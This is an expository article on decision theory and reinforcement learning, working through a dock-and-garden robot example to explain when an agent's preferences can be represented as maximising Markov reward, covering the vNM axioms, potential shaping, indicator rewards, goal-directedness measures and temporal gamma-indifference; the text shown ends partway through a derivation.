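# Representing agents with non-standard preferences as reward maximisers, and whether decision formalisms are equally expressive

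## What it means to represent an agent as a reward maximiser

Researchers in economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence often model an agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, as maximising a single quantity. In decision theory this quantity is utility. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, it is a sum of rewards. Real agents often do not fit this model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume a constant discount rate and indifference to risk. A large behavioural literature describes people as sensitive to risk and as discounting hyperbolically, which means steeply over short delays and more gently over longer ones. Other agents leave some options unranked,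 or give one concern strict priority over another.

Some of these agents can be redescribed as reward maximisers. Others become reward maximisers once they have a memory or a clock, and for others no single reward suffices. Which case applies depends a good deal on whether the reward has to reproduce the agent's best behaviour or its whole ranking of behaviours, and whether it has to do so in one environment or in all of them.

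### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent repeatedly observes and acts, and the environment is whatever responds to its actions. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far, while a trajectory is a complete sequence, possibly infinite. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a general setting in which both the next observation and the next action may depend on the entire history.

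Most of the theory uses a simpler setting, the Markov decision process (MDP). The agent sees the current state of the environment, and that state and the agent's chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The reward function assigns a number to each transition, which is a combination of state, action and next state. Such a reward is Markov because it depends only on the latest transition.

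A two-state example is enough for most purposes. A robot is either at its dock or in a garden, with an open gate between them. It starts at the dock, and at each step it can stay where it is or go through the gate. The reward function R₁ gives 1 for each step the robot stays at the dock, 3 for each step it stays in the garden, and 0 for going through the gate in either direction. The value of γ is ½.

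The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. This is exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ. The robot's weights are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 when it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 when it is seventeen steps away. Discounting keeps the sum finite over an endless future, and one can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

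The value of a policy is its expected return from the start, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. The robot has three fixed patterns of behaviour to choose from:

- Stay: it never leaves the dock, and earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.
- Settle: it goes to the garden and remains there, for 0 + 3/2 + 3/4 + … = 3.
- Shuttle: it goes back and forth for ever, and earns 0.

Settle is optimal under R₁. (Strictly there are four deterministic policies, since a robot that never leaves the dock may have either plan for the garden. The difference never shows in what it does, so both versions have the value 2.)

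In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a scalar reward, a signal consisting of one number at a time. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* offers proofs that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks, the last of which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true, without affirming or refuting it. The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. If the conditions are exact, any goal that no Markov reward expresses must break at least one of them, and the remaining question is whether a goal can reasonably do so.

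### Preferences and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Testing the hypothesis requires an account of goals that does not already mention reward. Decision theory supplies one, the preference relation. A ≽ B means that the agent regards A as at least as good as B; if B ≽ A as well, the agent is indifferent between them. The agent compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For an agent acting over time, the natural outcomes are histories, since a policy in a partly random environment amounts to a lottery over histories.

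In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the four conditions, known as the vNM axioms, under which such preferences behave like the maximisation of an expected number. The examples below come mostly from Bowling and colleagues and from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A person who likes apples and bananas equally well meets this condition, because indifference is a verdict. A person who has no view on whether teaching two more people to read is better than enabling two more people to reach sixty does not meet it.
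- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up holding A again with less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C, for every C and every probability of C short of certainty. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however biased the coins, provided the bias is the same.
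- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people insist that they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. The same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

The vNM theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns one number to each outcome, such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) formalised the theorem for finitely many outcomes in the proof assistant Lean 4, so a computer has checked the proofs of the utility function's existence and uniqueness. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) notes that the theorem compresses preferences over uncountably many lotteries into one number per outcome.

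Uniqueness here means uniqueness up to scale and origin. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have ¾. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and it represents the same preferences. So does any scale made by multiplying the first by a positive number and adding a constant. Other changes that keep the outcomes in order can alter preferences between lotteries. For example, an even chance of 2 or 4 has an expected utility of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 of an even chance of 0 or 5. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second lottery's expected utility to 5, so it is now preferred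 to the first.

This freedom applies to the utility of whole histories, but not always to single rewards. Adding 1 to every reward in an environment that never ends does not change how policies rank, because it raises the value of every policy by the same 1/(1 − γ). If an episode can end early, the same change rewards the agent for prolonging it.

An agent that meets the axioms behaves as if it computed expected utilities, but it may not actually compute them. Whether an agent meets the axioms can also depend on what one counts as an outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) examines decision-makers who care about both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. For example, a doctor might care whether a patient would have recovered untreated. Critics had objected that such preferences violate the vNM axioms and lead to money pumps. The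 violations can arise when outcomes include only realised results, but the preferences satisfy all four axioms when outcomes also include the counterfactual results. Similarly, a robot that cares which route it took to the garden looks inconsistent if one records only where it ended up, so one can count its whole history as the outcome instead.

A utility over histories may depend on the entire history. It decomposes into discounted Markov rewards only if the agent's preferences satisfy a further axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

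### What a representation has to reproduce

If a reward function represents an agent, the agent's policy must at least be optimal for that reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this requirement leaves much about the agent's preferences unspecified. In a small grid world with a goal square and a fire square, the task of reaching the goal as fast as possible does not determine whether walking into the fire is any worse than idling at the start.

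They therefore consider richer targets, such as a set of acceptable policies. A reward can realise such a set strictly, by making every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse, or loosely, by giving every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. R₁ loosely realises the set containing Stay and Settle, because Stay has a value of 2 and Settle has a value of 3, while Shuttle has a value of 0. Raising the reward for staying at the dock from 1 to 1.5 would raise Stay's value to 3, equal to Settle's, so the new reward would also realise the set strictly.

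A policy ordering is a more demanding target still, because it ranks every policy against every other, with ties allowed. Abel and colleagues work with partial orderings, and they also study orderings of individual trajectories. The most demanding target is the agent's preferences over all lotteries over histories, which is how Bowling and colleagues define a goal. These preferences include comparisons between lotteries that no policy in a given environment could produce.

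A reward that meets a stronger target also meets the weaker ones, but the robot example shows that the converse is false. The table lists R₁ and two alternatives.

| | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying at the dock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for going from dock to garden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for staying in the garden | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Reward for going from garden to dock | 0 | 0 | −2 |
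| Value of Stay | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Value of Settle | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Value of Shuttle | 0 | 4/3 | 0 |

Settle is optimal under both R₁ and R₂. Stay and Shuttle are suboptimal under both, but R₁ ranks Stay higher and R₂ ranks Shuttle higher.

Whether the disagreement matters depends on the purpose of the translation. Skalse and Abate study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Any reward with the right optimal policy may be enough to imitate the demonstrator, but it is not enough to find out what the demonstrator wants. Someone who has only watched the robot settle in the garden cannot tell R₁ from R₂, and so could not say whether the robot should wait at the dock or keep crossing if it could no longer stay in the garden.

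R₃ gives every policy exactly the same value as R₁, even though it looks less like R₁ than R₂ does. It is obtained from R₁ by potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each transition. Here Φ is 0 at the dock and 2 in the garden. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(starting state), so the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, which is zero here. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the complete list of changes that preserve the policy ordering of an MDP: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and any redistribution of reward among possible next states that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state.

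### One environment or all of them

A reward function in the format of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, including those that cannot occur. Redistribution can change these impossible entries freely. For example, while the gate is open, the robot never remains at the dock after trying to go through, so the reward for that transition can be 0 or 10 without altering the value of any policy.

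If the gate is locked, Settle and Shuttle both become pushing at the gate forever. If the idle entry was 0, pushing earns nothing and Stay is best, with a value of 2. If it was 10, pushing earns 20 and Stay is the worst policy. So two reward functions that order all policies identically in one environment can make opposite behaviour optimal in another. Potential shaping is safer because it preserves the optimal policies in every MDP with the same states, actions and discount rate. When R₃ is carried over to the locked gate by the same formula, it still has the same optimal policies as R₁.

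So a translation that works in one known environment is weaker than one that works in all environments. Abel and colleagues prove that, for some tasks and sets of environments, each environment has a reward that realises the task, but no single reward realises it in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may then have no adequate reward to write down. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals without reference to any environment. A reward that reproduces an agent's preferences over all lotteries of histories already determines what to do about locked gates. This requires the agent to have well-behaved preferences over a vast range of histories, most of which it will never meet.

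### The form of a goal and what it stands for

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics that clarifies these comparisons. An active sentence and a passive one differ in syntax but can have the same semantics, because they can describe the same event. They argue that reward belongs to the syntax of a goal. Rewards are atoms that combine across time and possible futures into values. The semantics is the preference over policies that the rewards and values represent. A reward of 7 therefore has meaning only when combined with a rule for aggregating rewards (here, the expected discounted sum) and a rule for deriving preferences from the resulting values.

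On this view R₁ and R₃ are two ways of writing one goal, and potential shaping rewrites the reward without changing the goal. Less careful rewriting changes the goal too. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who, to stay motivated in training, sets herself the extra goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless she also minds getting slower, her best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again. The same problem arises for the robot if R₁ gains a bonus of 12 for entering the garden with no matching penalty for leaving it. Shuttle then becomes optimal, with a value of 16 against 15 for Settle.

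The distinction leaves open how much a goal's meaning includes. Abel and Ho mostly identify the meaning with the ordering of policies, but when they discuss shaping they speak of preserving the optimal behaviour, which is a weaker requirement. R₁ and R₂ express the same goal if the meaning is the optimal behaviour, but different goals if it is the ordering of all policies.

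## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising something

If a reward only has to make the agent's policy optimal, we can always construct one without knowing anything about what the agent wants. The reward is 1 when the agent takes the action its policy prescribes in the current state, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then gives the largest possible reward at every step, so no other policy can do better.

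Shuttle, in which the robot moves between dock and garden for ever, is the worst of the three patterns under R₁. The reward of this kind for Shuttle, its indicator reward, is 1 for going through the gate in either direction and 0 for staying put. With γ = ½, Shuttle is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Settle is worth 1 because it matches Shuttle only on the first step, and Stay is worth 0.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward. The proof assigns a reward of 0 to any action the policy might take and −1 to any action it never takes. If the policy is deterministic, it is then the only optimum, apart from variants that differ in states the agent never reaches. For a random policy, the result is much weaker. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to stay or cross. It might take either action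 in either place, so every reward is 0, and Stay, Settle and Shuttle are all just as good as tossing the coin. No other Markov reward would make tossing the coin the only optimum, because a random policy in an MDP amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones, and a mixture cannot have a higher expected return than the best policy in it.

The construction also covers behaviour that depends on the past. A robot that crosses only on prime-numbered steps doesn't always take the same action in the same place, so its reward has to depend on the history. The reward is 1 for whatever action the robot takes under its policy after that history. Skalse, Howe and colleagues credit this version to a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues.

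The indicator reward makes the chosen policy optimal, but there is no reason to expect it to rank the other policies as the agent would. It ranks them by how often they agree with the chosen policy, with early steps counting for more. The construction does not use the transition probabilities, so the same table of rewards makes the same policy optimal across environments, whether the gate is open, locked or stuck half the time.

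### Utility over histories as a sum of rewards

Another construction starts from an agent's preferences instead of its behaviour, and it reproduces all of those preferences. Suppose the agent's preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy the vNM axioms, so that each history h has a utility u(h). Bowling and colleagues define the reward for making transition t after history h as the resulting change in utility, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h with t added at the end.

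Suppose the robot's owner wants it to water the garden, which it does by staying there for a step, and then to come home.

| Step | Utility of the history so far | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | none |
| Goes to the garden | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Stays and waters | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Goes home | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The rewards add up to 10, the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate utilities cancel in pairs, like the added terms in potential shaping, and leave the last utility minus the first, 10 − 0. Every history's total reward equals its utility, so ranking all lotteries over histories by expected total reward gives the same order as the agent's preferences.

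A reward that depends on the history requires memory. If the robot goes into the garden and comes straight out again, the owner might give that history a utility of −1. The reward for going home is then −1 − 1 = −2, although the same transition had a reward of 6 after watering. Specifying R₁ takes four numbers however long the robot runs. Specifying a history-dependent reward takes two numbers for the first step, four for the second and eight for the third, which comes to more than two million over twenty steps. Bowling and colleagues remark that the vNM axioms make the reward hypothesis hold "trivially" in this sense, but that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute the reward. A Markov reward requires a further axiom, and some agents need only a finite memory.

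The optimal policy may also need to depend on the history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe an agent that can reach a junction by two routes and leave it by two exits. The vNM axioms allow the agent to prefer one exit after the first route and the other after the second, so it must remember which route it took to choose the exit it prefers.

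The telescoping reward is less trivial than the indicator reward, because it exists only if the agent has a utility over histories. Someone with cyclic preferences has no such utility, but her trades still maximise an indicator reward that gives 1 for each trade she makes.

### The objection that such descriptions are empty

If every policy maximises some reward, then knowing that an agent maximises some reward does not help predict what it will do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a post on coherence arguments. These arguments hold that violating the vNM axioms leaves an agent open to exploitation, so a sufficiently capable AI system will behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Some people concluded that such a system would pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's answer: any behaviour maximises some utility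 function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. It also notes that Shah does not formally define goal-directed behaviour, which leaves the second premise resting on intuition.

The strength of the objection depends on what the reward may refer to. Suppose the reward may depend only on the robot's location, with x for each step that begins at the dock and y for each step that begins in the garden. Stay is then worth 2x, Settle x + y, and Shuttle 4x/3 + 2y/3. Stay is best if x is larger, and Settle is best if y is larger. Shuttle is never the only optimum, and it ties for best only if x and y are equal, in which case every policy does. So an observer could refute the claim that the robot cares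 only about its location by watching it shuttle. The replies to the objection all try to restrict the description in a similar way, but they differ in how much they exclude.

### Asking for a goal simpler than the policy

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished a physical stance, which predicts a system from its physical make-up, from an intentional stance, which predicts it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) chooses between them by comparing how simple the two descriptions are. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to state. The Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe by its goal of winning than by its policy network, which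 is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

Their formal version defines a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues by taking the best action most of the time. The observer starts with even odds that the system is a device or an agent, and updates them by Bayes' rule as the system moves. In the experiments, the system moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent could aim for one of the balloons.

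A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, at odds of more than two hundred million to one. One that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent, at odds of more than 900 to one. Another took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, but was still classified as an agent because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description fitted this path far better if agents had to keep a single goal, but the agent description fitted far better if they could occasionally switch goals. How the same behaviour was classified therefore depended on which goals the observer considered.

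By this standard the indicator reward is no simpler than the policy, because writing down the reward means writing down the policy. The test has a limit, though. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program, then a short goal also yields a short device, which is a program that contains the goal and a planner. As Orseau and colleagues point out, describing an agent as a device then adds only a bounded amount to the description's length. They suggest counting computation time as well, but this can bias the test towards agents, since an agent's planning time isn't counted, and almost everything may start to look like an agent. Their remedy is to penalise complicated goals more heavily. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

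### Why simplicity does not separate wants from mistakes

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent plans nearly optimally. People do not plan this well, so anyone inferring what a person wants must also infer what planning mistakes that person makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person's planning as a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy and represents all of the person's rationality and bias. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy if the planner turns the reward into that policy. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that returns it whatever the reward.

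One would expect a preference for simple explanations to remove such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not, using these pairs:

- a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the indicator reward;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the indicator reward.

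The argument starts with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the pairs above. Each of those pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. The sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, with real desires and real biases, can be at most slightly simpler than those pairs, so we cannot single it out by its simplicity.

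The same reasoning applies to reversing an explanation. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, or she may prefer coffee and reliably choose what she likes least. Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. To describe those people fully, one would have to specify how strong the effect is and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is false,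 the sensible pair is still only as simple as the degenerate ones.

More observation does not help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows the whole policy. The uncertainty can also be harmful. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann note that whatever an assistant does for a person whose reward it does not know, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss. The observer needs a normative assumption, meaning a premise about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake, so they presumably share such premises already.

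### Asking for predictions

A description also has content if we can use it to predict what the agent will do in circumstances that weren't used to construct it. R₁ and the indicator reward for Settle both make Settle optimal while the gate is open. If the gate is locked, the indicator reward makes it optimal to push at the gate for ever, since it gives 1 for every attempt to cross. Under R₁, which gives 0 for a failed attempt, it is optimal to wait at the dock. We could therefore tell the two apart by watching the robot at a locked gate. A defender of the indicator reward could add a clause about locked gates, but only after seeing what the robot did.

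*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. For each level of success an agent could attain, it takes the most random policy that attains it, to avoid assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than uniform guessing does, in log probability. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and cheese lies on one side. The mouse scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum, if it always does. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the basic measure does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

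The measure needs a separate safeguard against the indicator reward. MacDermott and colleagues observe that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They therefore define utility over other variables, such as the states of the environment, and mention a penalty on complex utilities as an alternative. The example of the robot that cares only about its location suggests that using other variables makes the measure considerably more informative, but the result then depends largely on which variables are chosen.

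The safeguard also does not always recover the goal that produced the behaviour. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent had to reach any square in a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the task became easier and the true goal predicted the optimal policy less well. A search over possible utility functions still found a high score, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved like an agent whose goal was only those squares.

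The score also covers only the situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies may receive very different scores if their first moves lead them to different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, because true goals should still predict behaviour when circumstances change. They leave this to future work, so the strongest version of this reply to the triviality objection has not yet been developed.

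Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it turns. Random movement is then as good as any other, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how one models the black hole's influence. They also worry more generally about how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain number of minutes. If we keep adding such conditions, the goal eventually becomes to make exactly the strokes the player makes, which is the indicator reward again. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness reflects the fit between a formal model and a system. Dennett would hardly object, since he regards the intentional stance as a way of predicting a system.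 A poor fit can still refute a particular model, provided the observer fixes the variables and the level of detail beforehand.

### Asking for beliefs and goals that stay consistent

One might instead require a single description of the agent to remain valid as it learns. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) attribute to a system the belief that it is in a particular environment and the desire for a success signal to occur at least once. The environment need not be the real one, and the system may never observe the signal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the mathematical companion paper, counts an attribution as permissible if the system's policy is optimal given that belief and desire.

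If an attribution is permissible, updating it on each new observation gives another permissible attribution. If the rest of the policy were not optimal for the updated problem, an agent could do better overall by following the original policy up to that point and then switching to a better one. This would contradict the assumption that the original policy was optimal.

The attributed beliefs update by Bayes' rule, except that they must also condition on success not having happened yet, even when it probably has. For example, suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step and cannot tell whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success, and if it failed, action B would bring the first. Only one success counts, so the agent should take B, as if it were certain that it had failed.

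This requirement excludes nothing for agents with unlimited memory. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some attribution. In the attribution that guarantees this, the agent believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would leave it no chance of success. This belief plays the same role as the indicator reward. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by the optimality of their behaviour.

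When an agent's memory is limited, its best policy may not fit any attribution that updates in the required way. In the problem of the absent-minded driver, for example, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first, so his best policy is to choose at random. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which attributions are permissible but not which are better, and they suspect that limits on what an agent can remember and compute will explain which are better.

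## When preferences over histories can be written as a reward

The telescoping reward can represent all preferences over histories that satisfy the vNM axioms, but it may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward can represent only some of these preferences. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, took the first step towards finding out which ones by asking whether an MDP with a single discount rate can always represent a rational agent's preferences.

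### Why one discount rate is not enough

Pitis imagines someone walking along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. At each step she can stay on her path or jump down to the next one, but she cannot climb. The table lists seven plans with the utilities Pitis gives them. The last column gives their values in an MDP with γ = 0.9 whose rewards fit as many of the plans as possible.

| Plan | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
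|---|---|---|
| Low for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle and jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Stay in the middle for one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |
| Middle for ever | 0 | −20 |
| Start high and jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Stay high for one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High for ever | 50 | −30 |

The walker prefers staying high for ever to staying in the middle for ever, but the MDP reverses this preference. Changing γ does not help. Taking one step in the middle and then following a plan worth 80 has a value of 70, so the reward for the middle step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying in the middle for ever always has the higher value.

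The utilities do fit if each kind of step has its own discount, which multiplies the value of everything after that step. A step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and a step in the middle can have a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. Martha White, a reinforcement learning researcher, proposed discounts of this kind in 2017 for practical reasons.

In the MDP with γ = 0.9, the walker's best policy is still to jump down as soon as she can. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility both to the optimal policy and to any plan that departs from it for one step. That reward function may misrank plans that depart for longer. A designer who only needs the optimal policy can therefore keep a fixed discount rate, but an agent that never finds that policy may choose the worse of two suboptimal ones.

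Pitis derives the general form from seven axioms about prospects, each of which consists of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Four are the vNM axioms. A fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies whose differences can never show, like the two versions of Stay. The sixth is dynamic consistency: today's preference about tomorrow's choice agrees with the preference held tomorrow. These six imply that taking action a in state s and then following a policy has the utility

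R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of following the policy from the next state).

Under the last axiom, horizon continuity, the utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of never switching as n grows. Later steps must therefore eventually lose their influence, but a single multiplier Γ can exceed 1. Suppose the walker trips half the time when she tries to stay high, sliding down to the middle path, and the multiplier for the high step is 1.2. If she plans to stay high until she trips and then jump down, her utility U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(½U + ½ × 80), which gives U = 182.5. A walk in which she never trips would have unbounded utility, but its probability is zero.

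### Ignoring the past when comparing futures

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach almost the same form from preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories, and they add only one axiom to the vNM four. Memorylessness says that the past does not affect the comparison of futures. If a trajectory τ ends in some state, and L and M are lotteries over what happens from that state on, then

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M,

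where τ·L means τ followed by L. (The telescoping reward adds transitions at the end of a history. From here on they go at the beginning.)

The proof relies on the uniqueness of vNM utility up to scale and origin. Take a single transition t. Memorylessness implies that u(L) and u(t·L) rank all continuations L in the same order, so there must be a number r(t) and a positive number m(t) such that

u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L).

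Each transition thus has a reward and a multiplier on future value, which together replace the single number assigned to each trajectory. If the values of all policies exist, an optimal policy can depend only on the current state. As in Pitis's result, the multiplier can exceed 1.

### How a preference can state its own size

Bowling and colleagues wanted an axiom that names the discount. This looks difficult, because a preference relation contains only comparisons, and "half as much better" is a statement about amounts. Lotteries solve the problem. Suppose the gap between A and B is α times the gap between C and D:

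u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)).

Moving the negative terms across gives u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Dividing by 1 + α turns each side into the expected utility of a lottery, so the equation says that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ~ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C.

The earlier holiday example has this form. Amsterdam had utility 0, Bangkok ¾ and Cardiff 1, so the utility gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. With α = 3, the formula makes Bangkok for certain as good as a ¼ chance of Amsterdam and a ¾ chance of Cardiff, which is the indifference used to set Bangkok's utility.

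### Temporal γ-indifference

The new axiom applies this device to delay. Temporal γ-indifference says that, for every transition t and all lotteries A and B over finite histories,

q(t·A) + (1 − q)B ~ q(t·B) + (1 − q)A,

where q = 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. In words, putting t in front of both A and B shrinks the gap between them by the factor γ(t), whatever A and B are.

Suppose A is a concert, B is a lecture and t is an hour in a queue. You can choose between two coins. With the first, you queue and then attend the concert on heads, or attend the lecture at once on tails. The second swaps the concert and the lecture. If γ(t) = 1, you are indifferent between the coins when both are fair. You have to queue on heads either way, and you do not mind which event the queue delays, even if you much prefer the concert. If γ(t) = ½, you are indifferent when both coins land heads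 two thirds of the time.

Most of the proof is rearrangement. By the vNM theorem, the two sides of the axiom have equal expected utility. Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A),

and collecting the terms in A and the terms in B gives

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B).

The left side mentions only A and the right side only B, yet the equation holds for every pair. So u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) must be the same number for every history h. To find the number, take h to be the empty history, in which nothing has happened. The origin of a utility scale is free, so we can set the utility of the empty history to 0, and the number is then u(t), the utility of the transition on its own. Calling it r(t) gives

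u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. If the concert has utility 10, the lecture 2 and the queue −1, and γ(t) = ½, then queuing for the concert has utility 4 and queuing for the lecture has utility 0. In both cases, subtracting half the event's utility from the total leaves −1, the utility of the queue.

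This is the main half of the Markov Reward Theorem. The other half is that any such reward and discount produce preferences that satisfy all five axioms, so the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient. In the version published in 2023, Bowling and colleagues wrote out that half only for single histories. A later revision extends it to lotteries, which takes little more than averaging both sides of the formula, and comes with a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4.

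The discount function is the one in the axiom, and the reward is unique up to a positive factor, which leaves less freedom than potential shaping does. Every endless policy has the same value under R₁ as under R₃, but the two rewards give different preferences over finite histories. Under R₁, the one-step history of staying at the dock has utility 1 and the one-step history of crossing to the garden has utility 0, so staying is better. Under R₃, both have utility 1.

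### Agents that fail the axiom

Consider an agent that chooses a or b at each step and likes variety. It prefers ab to aa, and it prefers ba to bb. If its preferences satisfied the axiom, the first preference would mean

γ(a)(u(b) − u(a)) > 0,

so u(b) − u(a) would have to be positive. The second would mean

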